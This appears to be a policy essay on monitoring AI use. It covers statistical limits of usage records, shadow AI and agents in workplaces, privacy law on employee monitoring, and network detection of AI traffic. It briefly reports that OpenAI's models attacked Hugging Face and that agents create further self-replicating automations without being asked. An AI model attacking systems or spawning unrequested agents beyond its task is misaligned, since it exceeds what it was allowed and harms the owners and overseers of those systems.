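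A capability may also go unused for a long time after release, perhaps because nobody has thought to ask for it or because the people who want it have not yet found the right tools. Goemans and colleagues' argument implies that this will happen often, since a new method can suddenly draw more out of a model that millions of people have used without incident. Their argument against relying on evaluations before release therefore also applies to trusting a clean usage record.

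Even a very long record without misuse cannot rule out rare misuse. If an event has not occurred in n independent uses, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. Suppose a provider has examined ten million conversations and found none that helped somebody build a weapon. The true rate could still be as high as three in ten million, which would mean as many as 300 such conversations if the service handled a billion the following year. This calculation generously assumes that the provider would have recognised every case and that next year's users will resemble this year's.

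When a harm is common, investigators can use early cases to prevent later ones. If an insurer repeatedly refuses valid claims on a chatbot's advice, an investigator who discovers the pattern after fifty cases can prevent the next five thousand, and the insurer can pay the fifty customers what it owes them. A rare and severe harm may not provide enough early cases to learn from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists events without historical precedent as an unsolved problem, partly because incident databases are not a representative sample of what could go wrong.

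Monitoring can also detect misuse too late to prevent harm. Security teams track the mean time to detection, the average interval between the start of an incident and its discovery. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring to shorten this interval and reduce the number of undetected incidents. In the Claude Code campaign, the group had broken into some of its targets before Anthropic banned the accounts. An espionage victim can change its passwords and rebuild its machines, but after the release of a pathogen, an accurate log of the conversations that led to it would mainly help the police investigate.

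Supporters of monitoring can reply that severe harms usually take preparation. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably ask many questions over weeks, and a provider might spot the attempt long before it succeeded. This is a good argument for monitoring use, but the provider has to know which questions are worrying. A request about growing a common bacterium may come from a student or a poisoner. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know which steps are hard for a novice and how much its model helps with them, which it learns from evaluations.

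## The case for organisations watching their own networks and devices

An insurance firm is responsible for its customers' medical and financial details, whichever chatbot a claims handler pastes them into. This gives it a reason to monitor AI use that is unrelated to weapons or hacking campaigns. A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities may still run on the servers of a company that has no contract with the insurer.

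In the United States, the Safeguards Rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to run a security programme that protects customer information. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that an institution may break this rule if an employee sends such information to an unapproved AI service. Canale and Soulis point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to know which outside companies process the personal data it holds. Both duties apply regardless of how much computing power was used to train the AI model.

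Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor write that "organizations cannot govern what they cannot see." Security professionals add that a firm cannot negotiate a contract for a tool, remove it or warn customers about it until somebody at the firm knows it is there.

### From shadow IT to agents

This argument is older than generative AI. "Shadow IT" means hardware and software that staff use without their IT department's approval. Most of these staff mean well and need a tool sooner than the department can supply one. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. Companies need not ban the tools they find. In other research that Canale and Soulis cite, which followed 27 such systems after their discovery, companies phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest but put somebody in charge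 of them.

Chatbots made shadow IT much easier, because anyone with a browser could open a free account. The best-known early case is Samsung's, in 2023. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, recount that within about twenty days of the company allowing ChatGPT, three engineers had given it semiconductor source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting. Samsung responded by banning such tools. The engineers were using a chatbot that Samsung had approved without controlling what staff could send to it, although people often cite this as a case of shadow AI.

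Organisations now have to account for what agents do, as well as what staff paste into websites. An agent can install packages, write scripts and schedule tasks on a laptop without anyone approving the results. A company can also end up with agents without anyone installing a new product. According to Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, an employee may switch on an AI feature in software the company already pays for, or click "Allow" when a meeting assistant requests calendar access. Developers can connect a program to a model with a personal key and a single request. *AI Trust OS* (2026) argues that manual review cannot keep up, so a company's list of its AI systems is always incomplete.

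### How common it is

The most thorough survey of how staff use AI is now almost two years old. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, paid for part of the study, but the university researchers ran it independently.

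Two of its results appear often in arguments for monitoring: of employees who use AI at work, 44 per cent had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they had used it. Both figures include people who answered "rarely", and without them the figures fall to 31 and 42 per cent. Since 27 per cent of employees never used AI at work, the 44 per cent comes to about a third of all employees. The true share may be higher, because some people will not admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey.

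Press reports from 2026 give higher figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. These figures measure different things, since an unapproved tool is not necessarily banned. They also cannot establish a trend since the earlier survey, which asked different questions. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, notes that 87 per cent of executives in a survey for Nutanix, which sells cloud software, said shadow AI creates business risk. The survey measured their opinions, however, and they may know little about what their staff use.

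Telemetry, data that software collects automatically from devices and accounts, does not depend on what people admit. But most published figures come from firms that sell monitoring. One such firm, Reco, found that 80 per cent of the AI tools in its telemetry ran without IT oversight. It counted an average of 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees at small companies. Adebayo reports both figures in a contributed article. Both are based on the number of tools, which can differ greatly from the amount of use. If 900 people use an approved chatbot every day and four people each try a different browser extension once, 80 per cent of the company's AI tools are unapproved.

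Canale and Soulis cite another security vendor, which examined nearly 10,000 developers' working environments. It found at least one Model Context Protocol server, which supplies agents with tools, in 50.8 per cent of them. The vendor also estimates that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organisations. This estimate matters most to the case for monitoring, but it is also the hardest to check, because it depends on how the vendor counted the AI that security teams do not see. The vendor's customers may not be typical either, since companies that buy a discovery tool probably already suspect that they have AI they don't know about.

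IBM, which sells data security products, publishes an annual study of data breaches that links shadow AI to actual harm. In the 2025 edition, one in five of the 600 organisations studied reported a breach involving shadow AI. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled to 43 per cent, and that more than two-thirds of the organisations had no process for limiting shadow AI.

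Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. If half of all workers use unapproved tools, many breached organisations will have shadow AI whether or not it contributed to the breach. To measure the added risk, researchers would need to compare these organisations with similar ones that had not suffered a breach.

### What employers noticed and missed

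In August 2025, automated sensors at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) flagged files that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was uploading to ChatGPT. The files were contracting documents, sensitive but not classified. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after arriving in May. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* cites an official who said there were several alerts in the first week of August alone. CISA told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that this use was "short-term and limited".

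The sensors caught this because they checked what was leaving the network. A search for unapproved tools would have missed it, because the department had approved his use. The alerts allowed senior officials to review what he had uploaded, but the sensors did not stop the documents from reaching OpenAI. Politico made the matter public in January 2026. In February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask, among other things, whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files.

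On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, a small Pennsylvania bank, learned that somebody had used an unauthorised AI application to handle customer information. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed by the bank's parent company with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists names, social security numbers and dates of birth among the data disclosed. The parent company judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, although it had not disrupted the bank's operations and the company expected no material effect on its finances. According to WSGR Data Advisor, this was the first such report prompted by unauthorised use of AI rather than an outside attack. Several law firms soon announced investigations on behalf of possible claimants.

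The company did not disclose how the bank had discovered the incident, which application was involved or how many customers were affected. It promised to improve its monitoring, which suggests that it thought the existing monitoring was inadequate. Bello and Hastings add that an employee had used a personal account and device, which the company's own report does not mention. If they are right, software on the bank's laptops could not have detected the upload, but the bank might still have noticed customer records being transferred from its systems to that device.

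The case also shows how discovering an incident creates obligations. A company has four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material, so the period can begin only once someone knows about the incident. This gives a careless company some reason not to look. But not looking also carries a risk, because customers who sue may argue that a bank without technical controls failed to take reasonable care.

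An organisation's own monitoring can also detect AI that comes from outside, as Hugging Face's did when OpenAI's models attacked it.

### A model of unapproved tools

Canale and Soulis think agents will make unapproved tools multiply faster than earlier shadow IT did, and they use a simple mathematical model to explain why. In ordinary shadow IT, people adopt tools, and the company removes some of them or people stop using them. Once everyone inclined to adopt such tools has done so, the total levels off. Agents differ because they create further tools, which the model calls artifacts: scripts, automations and connections to other services. Some of these artifacts are agents themselves and can create more without anyone asking. The number of unapproved artifacts changes from month to month as follows:

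X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

- X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t.
- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent that month.
- ρ (rho) is the number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month with an agent's help.
- δ (delta) is the share of existing artifacts that disappears each month, because the company retires them or people abandon them.
- φ (phi) is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic.
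- σ (sigma) is the number of new artifacts each agentic artifact creates per month.

The average existing artifact produces σφ new artifacts each month. Suppose first that employees create nothing more, so that the last term is zero. The total is then multiplied by 1 − δ + σφ every month. This factor is above one when σφ > δ, which means that artifacts reproduce faster than they disappear. Above that threshold the total grows exponentially, even though no employee is adding to it, and below it the total shrinks.

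Below the threshold, the total settles where additions equal losses. Setting X(t+1) equal to X(t) and solving gives X = ρA/(δ − σφ).

In Canale and Soulis's worked case, every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent and creates half an artifact a month, so ρ is 0.5. At first, 5 per cent of artifacts disappear each month (δ = 0.05). The company then raises this to 15 per cent, and the total settles at 10 artifacts per employee. That result implies that σφ is 0.10, which would be true if, for example, one artifact in five were agentic and each of those made a new one every two months. With δ at 0.05, the total would eventually grow by 5 per cent a month and double about every 14 months. With δ at 0.15, the formula gives 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10), or 10. At that level, 1.5 artifacts per employee disappear each month and 1.5 are added, 1.0 by agentic artifacts and 0.5 by the employee.

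Ten artifacts per employee is still ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT in the same illustration. To get back to one just by retiring artifacts, the company would have to retire 60 per cent of them every month. Canale and Soulis therefore also recommend approved alternatives, which reduce the number of people using unapproved agents; tighter permissions, which reduce how much those agents can create; and a policy on automations, which can reduce the share that are agentic.

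Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not take them from any company. The result depends heavily on σ, and they know of no measurement of it. If σ were zero, the total in their case would settle at about 3.3 artifacts per employee instead of 10, and exponential growth would be impossible. The available data show that agents increasingly take actions, but not that the artifacts they build go on to build others. The model also leaves out limits that a real company would reach, such as its computing budget and the number of tasks worth automating, and it counts a script that renames files the same as an agent with access to every customer's record. The model is a reason to measure σ, but it does not show that any company is above the threshold.

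### Whether finding it helps

A company must find an AI tool before it can decide to retire it, but this does not prove that looking for AI makes companies safer. The usual evidence is IBM's 2025 study, in which organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. VentureBeat (2025) puts the average cost of a breach involving unauthorised AI at $4.63 million, only $190,000 above the $4.44 million average for all breaches. Neither comparison isolates the effect of monitoring. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may be careless in other ways that make breaches expensive. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without monitoring, or introduce it in some departments before others.

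Even a company that found every AI tool its staff used would miss some harms. Bello and Hastings cite Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Nobody had checked the citations, and software that looks for confidential data leaving the firm would not have caught the error. The insurer faces the same problem if its claims handler believes a wrong answer from an approved chatbot.

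Once a company finds unapproved AI, it can block the tool, tell the user about its policy, or offer an approved alternative. Critics of blocking often cite Bello and Hastings's conclusion that prohibition leaves the remaining risk close to the baseline, but Bello and Hastings defined prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls. In their scoring model, a company's risk falls as it adds up to seven kinds of technical control, such as software that blocks AI websites or scans outgoing files. A written ban alone therefore leaves risk at the baseline by definition, and the model cannot show what happens when a company enforces its ban by blocking the websites. Bello and Hastings themselves describe the model as directional rather than empirical.

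Survey evidence against bans has a different weakness, which is that it covers only people who use AI and so leaves out employees who obeyed a ban by avoiding it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 67 per cent of AI users whose employers banned generative AI reported behaviour such as uploading company information or breaking AI policies, compared with 56 per cent where the employer had a policy to guide use and 33 per cent where it had none. They suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. But a ban could cut the number of users by nine-tenths and still leave a high rate of rule-breaking among those who remain. Employers may also have introduced bans because their staff were already uploading sensitive data.

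Organisations still have a good reason not to rely on blocking AI tools. Canale and Soulis warn that staff who lose access on a company laptop may turn to their own phones, which the company cannot monitor. Some will do this and others will give up, in proportions that probably depend on how useful the tool was.

Canale and Soulis prefer to inform users. When their program finds an agent on a laptop, it displays a notice explaining the company's policy and listing approved tools, and the user has to acknowledge it. They contrast this with Microsoft's discovery product, whose deployment guidance states that "end users are not notified or affected". A notice should help people who do not know the rules, though it will do less for those who know them and hide what they do. Many people are unsure of the rules. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of AI users had used a tool at work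 without knowing whether they were allowed to.

Nobody has yet tested these notices on a real workforce. Canale and Soulis evaluated their program on one workstation with artificial agents, and they acknowledge that people may tire of repeated messages. The program scans once an hour, so a notice may arrive after the data has left. A company also cannot assume that better-informed staff will behave better. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46 per cent of those without it, and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. The trained employees checked AI output more often, though.

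Offering an approved tool addresses the reason people turn to other tools, and a contract can stop the provider from training on the company's data, but this does not end unapproved use. Gillespie and colleagues found that 42 per cent of AI users had a tool from their employer and 70 per cent used free public ones, so at least 12 per cent must have used both. Moreover, people at Samsung and CISA put the sensitive material into tools they had permission to use.

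A company with sensitive records therefore has good reason to offer an approved tool and block the particular data that must not leave, as the DHS sensors were meant to do, while using notices for less serious cases. The support for this approach comes from a few incidents and from reasoning about why people use unapproved tools, since no one has compared the alternatives in a trial. The approach also requires closer monitoring than checking tools against a list. To stop a claims handler from pasting in a medical history, the insurer's software has to examine the text the handler enters.

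## The case against watching users

Software that checks a claims handler's prompts for customers' medical histories also reads any personal questions the handler asks. Someone who has a chatbot open all day may ask it about a rash, a divorce or a debt, and the software has to examine a prompt to tell whether it is private. Governing models largely avoids this problem. Ansari notes that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

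People tell chatbots private things. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI model run on their own machines found personal health information in 21 per cent of the conversations. It rated 3.6 per cent, about 6,500, as a high or extreme privacy risk because of details such as a stigmatised condition or a precise location. These rates may not hold for a European office, since people in the countries studied often use chatbots in place of doctors, who are scarce there. The rates could also be too low, because people willing to give researchers their whole chat history probably have less to hide than those who refuse.

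Similarly, 47 per cent of survey respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 27 per cent for mental health support and 13 per cent for legal guidance. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) disclosed diagnoses, trauma and money troubles, often while using the chatbot for something seemingly unrelated.

Someone who reads a user's conversations can also learn things the user never meant to disclose. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examined 240 conversations and reports that at least one sensitive attribute could be correctly inferred in 239 of them, and all six of the most sensitive attributes in 108. These conversations were about mental health, so the result does not carry over to ordinary office prompts, but it shows how much one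 private conversation can reveal if a monitoring system captures it.

### Discipline, courts and silence

A log collected for one purpose can be used for others. An insurer that stores prompts to trace leaks of customer data can just as easily search them for the word "union". A provider with a filter that detects questions about nerve agents could change it to detect questions about a banned book.

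Outsiders may also demand the records. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal confidentiality of conversations with a doctor, and that courts can subpoena them. In 2025 a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, even though the users had no part in the dispute. If a company never logs a conversation, it has no log to hand over or have stolen.

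The evidence that monitoring gets repurposed is stronger for employers than for governments. Employers have disciplined people over private messages, and two court cases below concern such discipline. The fear that governments will turn AI safety monitoring into censorship rests mostly on analogy with other kinds of surveillance.

Monitoring for rare misuse also exposes many innocent people's conversations to review. Suppose a service has ten million users, a hundred of whom want help with a weapon, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It flags 90 of the hundred and about 10,000 others, so if a reviewer reads the conversations of everyone flagged, more than 99 per cent of those people will have done nothing wrong. The problem is much smaller for an employer looking for breaches of its AI policy, because 44 per cent of employees who use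 AI at work admit to such breaches.

People who feel watched may stop asking AI sensitive questions. The best way to measure this would be to monitor some users but not others and compare what they ask. No such experiment appears to have been published for AI, so the evidence comes from self-reports. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who use chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Participants lacked confidence in privacy law and often avoided discussing these topics with chatbots. The study found no evidence that popular chatbots proactively monitor users for the police, so the possibility of a subpoena may be enough to deter people.

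In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study, participants used a panel that showed them the private data in their prompts. Seven reported becoming more careful. One had started removing or faking private details before sending a prompt, which is what a security team would want. The study did not measure whether people also gave up questions they needed to ask, which would be the harmful kind of chilling effect.

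However, *Engagement-Optimized Care* found that people who knew a lot about how AI companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. Many users may complain about monitoring but carry on as before. Others may switch to their own phones, as Canale and Soulis warn, but nobody has measured how many do.

### Employers, internet providers and states

An employer, an internet provider and a government may each hold a record that somebody opened ChatGPT at 10.15. Who holds the record greatly affects what the person can do about it and what may happen to them as a result.

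The employer has the best reason to monitor AI use, because it owns the laptop and is responsible for the data on it. But it can also dismiss the person it is monitoring, so employees rarely consent freely. They can avoid some monitoring. The claims handler, for example, can use a personal phone and a mobile connection to ask an AI model about a rash, but may have to change jobs to avoid monitoring of questions that are part of the work.

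An internet provider carries the traffic of a whole household, including children, at all hours. It isn't responsible for the work people do with AI, so it has less reason to watch them. Customers usually accept its contract without reading it. They can switch to another provider if there is one, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites they visit from the provider but lets the VPN's operator see them. The provider can't read an encrypted prompt, but the size and timing of messages can sometimes reveal its topic. It can also block a service, or pass its records to someone with the power to dismiss or imprison the user.

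A state does not ask each person for consent to be monitored, and people can escape its reach only by leaving the country. It can prosecute them, and it may also monitor them in secret, so they do not know there is anything to challenge. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a system that gave its security services direct access to mobile phone traffic, because the law lacked adequate safeguards against abuse.

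The state can also compel employers and internet providers to hand over the data they hold. Limiting what they keep therefore limits what the state can obtain, and a law requiring internet providers to retain records of AI use would remove that limit. The insurer's reasons for scanning its own laptops do not justify such a law, because they depend on its responsibility for particular customers' data.

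### The law on monitoring workers

In the European Union, an employer that monitors staff must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis explain how this applies to software that looks for AI on laptops. The employer needs a legal basis, usually its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent will seldom be valid, for the reason just given. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a ministry would need another basis. The monitoring must also be necessary for its purpose. If blocking one kind of file would protect customers equally well, the insurer will struggle to justify reading every prompt.

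Under the related duty of data minimisation, the employer may collect only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". It must also tell employees about the collection. If monitoring is likely to put their rights at high risk, the employer must first assess in writing whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that a program scanning every laptop every hour needs such an assessment.

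The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal health, religious or political beliefs, sexual orientation or union membership, and a legitimate interest alone does not justify processing them. An insurer that stores all prompts will collect such data, even unintentionally.

National law may restrict workplace monitoring further. French employers must disclose a device before using it to collect personal information about an employee. The French data protection authority's guidance treats permanent surveillance as generally excessive and requires employers to check that no less intrusive method exists. French employers with at least fifty staff must also inform and consult the works council, which represents employees, before introducing monitoring. German employers generally need the works council's agreement.

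The leading European judgment is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, which has more members than the EU and includes the United Kingdom. In 2007 a Romanian company recorded an engineer's Yahoo Messenger conversations in real time, including messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

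Because a private company had done the monitoring, the question in Strasbourg was whether Romania had protected the engineer's private life and correspondence. The court decided that it had not. According to the Council of Europe, the Romanian courts had failed to establish whether he had received prior notice, what specific reasons justified the monitoring, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The judgment lists six matters that national courts should consider:

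1. whether the employer told the employee clearly and in advance that it might monitor communications, and how;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the flow of messages or their content, all messages or some, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for content;
4. whether it could have achieved its aim without reading the full content;
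5. what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the aim it had declared;
6. whether there were adequate safeguards, in particular to stop the employer from reading content without having given notice.

The insurer could buy a system that blocks prompts containing a customer's medical history and then discards the text, or one that stores every employee's prompts for a year and lets any manager search them. Even if the insurer announces whichever system it buys, the storage system does badly on the second and fourth points, and a manager who uses it to find out who is looking for another job fails the fifth.

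However, the six points are not a precise rule. National courts weigh them together, and the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion over how to regulate the matter. The case also concerned messages between people, and a court might not treat a prompt as correspondence because it has no human recipient. But a question about the user's own illness is plainly part of private life.

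American federal law restricts the interception of electronic communications but allows it when one party consents, and employers commonly get that consent by having staff acknowledge a policy. In 1993 a California appeal court ruled against Nissan employees whose managers had read and printed their personal emails. The employees had signed a form limiting company computers to company business, and the court found that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, and federal labour law restricts spying on union activity. But a clear notice that the company may read everything gives an American employer considerable protection, whereas a European employer would still have to justify the reading.

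### When the monitoring tool is itself high-risk AI

Many monitoring products now use AI to classify prompts or score users, which may bring them under the EU's AI Act. The Act treats the use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, and attaches duties to it such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly. Systematic monitoring is enough, even if the system does not evaluate anyone, and it need not affect pay or hours. "Behaviour" includes following workplace rules and engaging with trade unions. The draft also leaves out several kinds of tool:

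- those that an employer uses exclusively to meet external legal obligations;
- those that serve purely to protect property and company assets, or for medical and safety reasons;
- those that warn only the worker, for instance that a message is about to go to the wrong recipient.

A tool that warns only the claims handler about a medical history in a prompt should therefore fall outside the high-risk category. One that alerts the security team probably does too, if the insurer uses it only to protect its data, though the draft does not specifically discuss AI prompts. A tool that ranks employees by how often they break the AI policy and sends the list to their managers would be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that tools that score workers' behaviour do not qualify, because such scoring is profiling.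 A proxy that only compares addresses with a fixed list may not count as AI.

Classification under the Act depends on the purpose the tool's maker intends. An employer that buys a security product and then uses it to assess staff may change that purpose, and can then take on the maker's duties under the Act. This is a useful check on repurposing, but only if someone outside management finds out about the new use.

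None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. They will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could buy a scoring tool in 2027 and remain outside the high-risk rules for years, but the GDPR would apply throughout. The Commission published draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026.

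### Collecting less

Supporters of monitoring reply that a well-designed system does not need to record everything. Canale and Soulis's detector looks for agents on laptops without reading prompts, conversations or file contents. It records the tool it found, the user, and the name of the server the tool contacts.

This limit is the most valuable, but it also hinders an investigator the most. A list of tools would not show whether the handler pasted in a medical history, and it would not have shown which files CISA's acting director uploaded to ChatGPT.

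Some privacy risk also remains. The name of a fertility or addiction app can reveal something private about its user. Canale and Soulis also concede that hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Eight scans a day over 220 working days would give 1,760 observations of each employee a year. European judges take such records seriously. In 2007 the Strasbourg court ruled against the United Kingdom over a college that had tracked an employee's phone calls, emails and web visits.

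Keeping a summary of a user's prompts can be worse than keeping the full text. Zaman and Hoque examined the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature keeps about users and found that it had saved more than 95 per cent of these notes without an explicit request. The feature tended to turn a passing mention of a symptom into a lasting statement about a diagnosis. A monitoring tool that summarised prompts could make the same mistake in an employee's file.

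A narrower limit is that the detector records the presence of secrets such as API keys, but never their values. An API key is a code that gives a program access to a paid AI account. Someone who steals the detector's logs therefore cannot use them to run up bills or read data through the account. But an investigator also cannot tell whether a key belongs to the company or the employee, or whether it matches one that has leaked online.

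One remedy is to store a fingerprint of the key, a short code computed from it that cannot practically be reversed, so that the software can match two copies. This works because keys are long and random. It would not protect a US social security number, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers and a computer can quickly try them all. In either case the software must read the secret before discarding it, so anyone who takes control of the software could read it too.

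Governments rarely need users' names to learn how AI affects an industry, so companies could share totals instead of individual records. Stein and colleagues suggest totals such as the volume of AI use by sector or region, and recommend either anonymising the data or using data that users have agreed to donate. Totals can show how widely a sector uses AI, but they are poor for catching attackers. For example, a national total would not have revealed the group behind the Claude Code campaign.

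Small totals can still identify people. If a report shows three users of a mental health chatbot in a team of twelve, and two after a colleague leaves, the manager can guess who the third was. The usual answer is to suppress small numbers, but this also hides new kinds of misuse while few people are involved. Whoever calculates the totals also still holds the original records.

Removing names from conversations protects users less than it might seem to. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the same donors' histories but left out messages in which people stated facts such as age, gender or religion. They then asked a model to infer the writer's characteristics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5 per cent of a person's history contained most of the information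 the model needed to infer country and gender.

Knowing that a writer is a young man in Brazil does not identify him, so the study does not show that anyone could re-identify the users in the logs. The model also misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly classify any user aged 45 or over. An investigator who relied on such guesses might look for the wrong person.

The last reply is to tell users about the monitoring, as European law requires anyway. But someone deliberately leaking data may then switch to another device. Canale and Soulis stress that a notice informs users but does not obtain their consent. Telling users also doesn't reduce what the employer collects. If fear of being watched does stop people from asking questions, a clear notice will strengthen that effect, though secret monitoring would avoid it only until someone found out.

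How long the records last and who can search them may matter as much as what they contain. An insurer could delete tool records after a month and let an investigator see a prompt only after a specific alert and with a second person's approval. Managers would then find it hard to browse a year of a colleague's AI use. But if the insurer learned in June of a leak that began in January, the tool records from the first months would be gone.

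## What a network can see from names, addresses and inspection

An insurer that wants to know which AI services its staff use, without reading what they write, can start with its network traffic. An employee's browser usually reveals the service's name twice before sending a prompt, once when it looks up the service's address and again when it opens the encrypted connection.

### From a name to an application

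If the insurer runs its own DNS resolver, the log shows that a particular laptop looked up chatgpt.com at 10.15, but not how much the handler used the site. Computers keep recent answers in memory and reuse them instead of looking the name up again. In Canale and Soulis's tests, Windows kept the answer for an AI provider's name for one to five minutes. A long conversation may also run over a single connection after one lookup.

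The second record comes from the ClientHello, the message that opens a TLS connection. It includes the site's name in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), because a machine that hosts many websites needs the name to choose the right certificate. The name has traditionally been sent as plain text because the two sides have not yet agreed on encryption keys. Network operators came to depend on the SNI after TLS 1.3 encrypted the server's certificate, which they had mostly read under TLS 1.2 (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026, *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations*). A program can put one name in this field and connect to a different service, so proxies usually check the name against other evidence, such as the certificate they get by contacting the server themselves.

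The destination address can also identify a service. Anthropic, for example, publishes the address ranges it uses for its API, so a network can identify a connection to one of them without seeing a domain name. Many other AI services use a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare that answers requests for many unrelated websites from the same addresses. In that case, the address may identify only the CDN.

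A cloud access security broker, a product that monitors and controls an organisation's use of online services, turns these records into a list of applications. One example is Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps. According to Microsoft's *Set up cloud discovery*, an administrator uploads logs from the company's firewalls and proxies, and the software compares the traffic data with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and reports which ones people used. It updates the results four times a day, so the insurer may learn of an upload hours later.

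The level of detail in the report depends on the logs. The training course *Cloud App Security and traffic logs* lists the fields the software looks for, including the user, the source and destination addresses, the web address and the amount of data. If the firewall does not record users' names, the insurer may learn only that a machine in the claims department contacted ChatGPT.

By default, the software cannot discover an application missing from its catalogue, according to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*. Suppose a start-up launches a website on Monday that summarises insurance claims, and the handler uses it on Tuesday. The firewall records the site's name, the time and the amount of data, just as it would for ChatGPT. But the software identifies AI by matching names against the catalogue, and the new site is not in it, so the software does not distinguish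 this visit from the thousands of ordinary ones in the log. An administrator who hears about the site can add it as a custom application and, if the insurer still has the old logs, search them for earlier visits.

Microsoft keeps adding to the catalogue. It has elsewhere put the total at over 34,000 applications, more than 1,000 of them for generative AI. *Discover risks in AI model providers and MCP servers with Microsoft Defender* (Sela, 2025) gave a figure of over 35,000 and announced that the catalogue would now include model providers and the remote tools that agents use. Existing entries also go out of date. Microsoft warns that vendors may change their web addresses or use different ones for their desktop and mobile versions, so a company may block one version of an application and miss another. Canale and Soulis's list is much shorter, with 184 AI hosts and address ranges, but an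 early version still left out one of Anthropic's ranges.

A listed name can also receive traffic that has nothing to do with AI. Canale and Soulis mark eight of their entries as shared in this way, including huggingface.co, the site of the company that OpenAI's models attacked. If the maker of the insurer's word processor adds an AI assistant, the assistant's traffic may go to the same names the word processor already uses.

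### Decrypting the traffic

The insurer cannot use the website's name to tell its own ChatGPT account from the handler's private one, because both accounts use the same site. To tell them apart on the network, it has to decrypt the traffic with the kind of proxy described earlier. When the browser requests chatgpt.com, the proxy connects to the real site and checks its certificate. It then creates a substitute certificate for chatgpt.com and signs it with the company's own certificate. The laptop trusts that signature, so the proxy can read the prompt before passing it on.

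With decryption, the insurer can read the prompt, any file the handler uploads, and login details that may show whose account it is. It could then allow its own account and block private ones. Decryption can also help detect unlisted services. Many relays copy the format of OpenAI's API, so a proxy could recognise a request to a language model by its structure, whatever the site's name.

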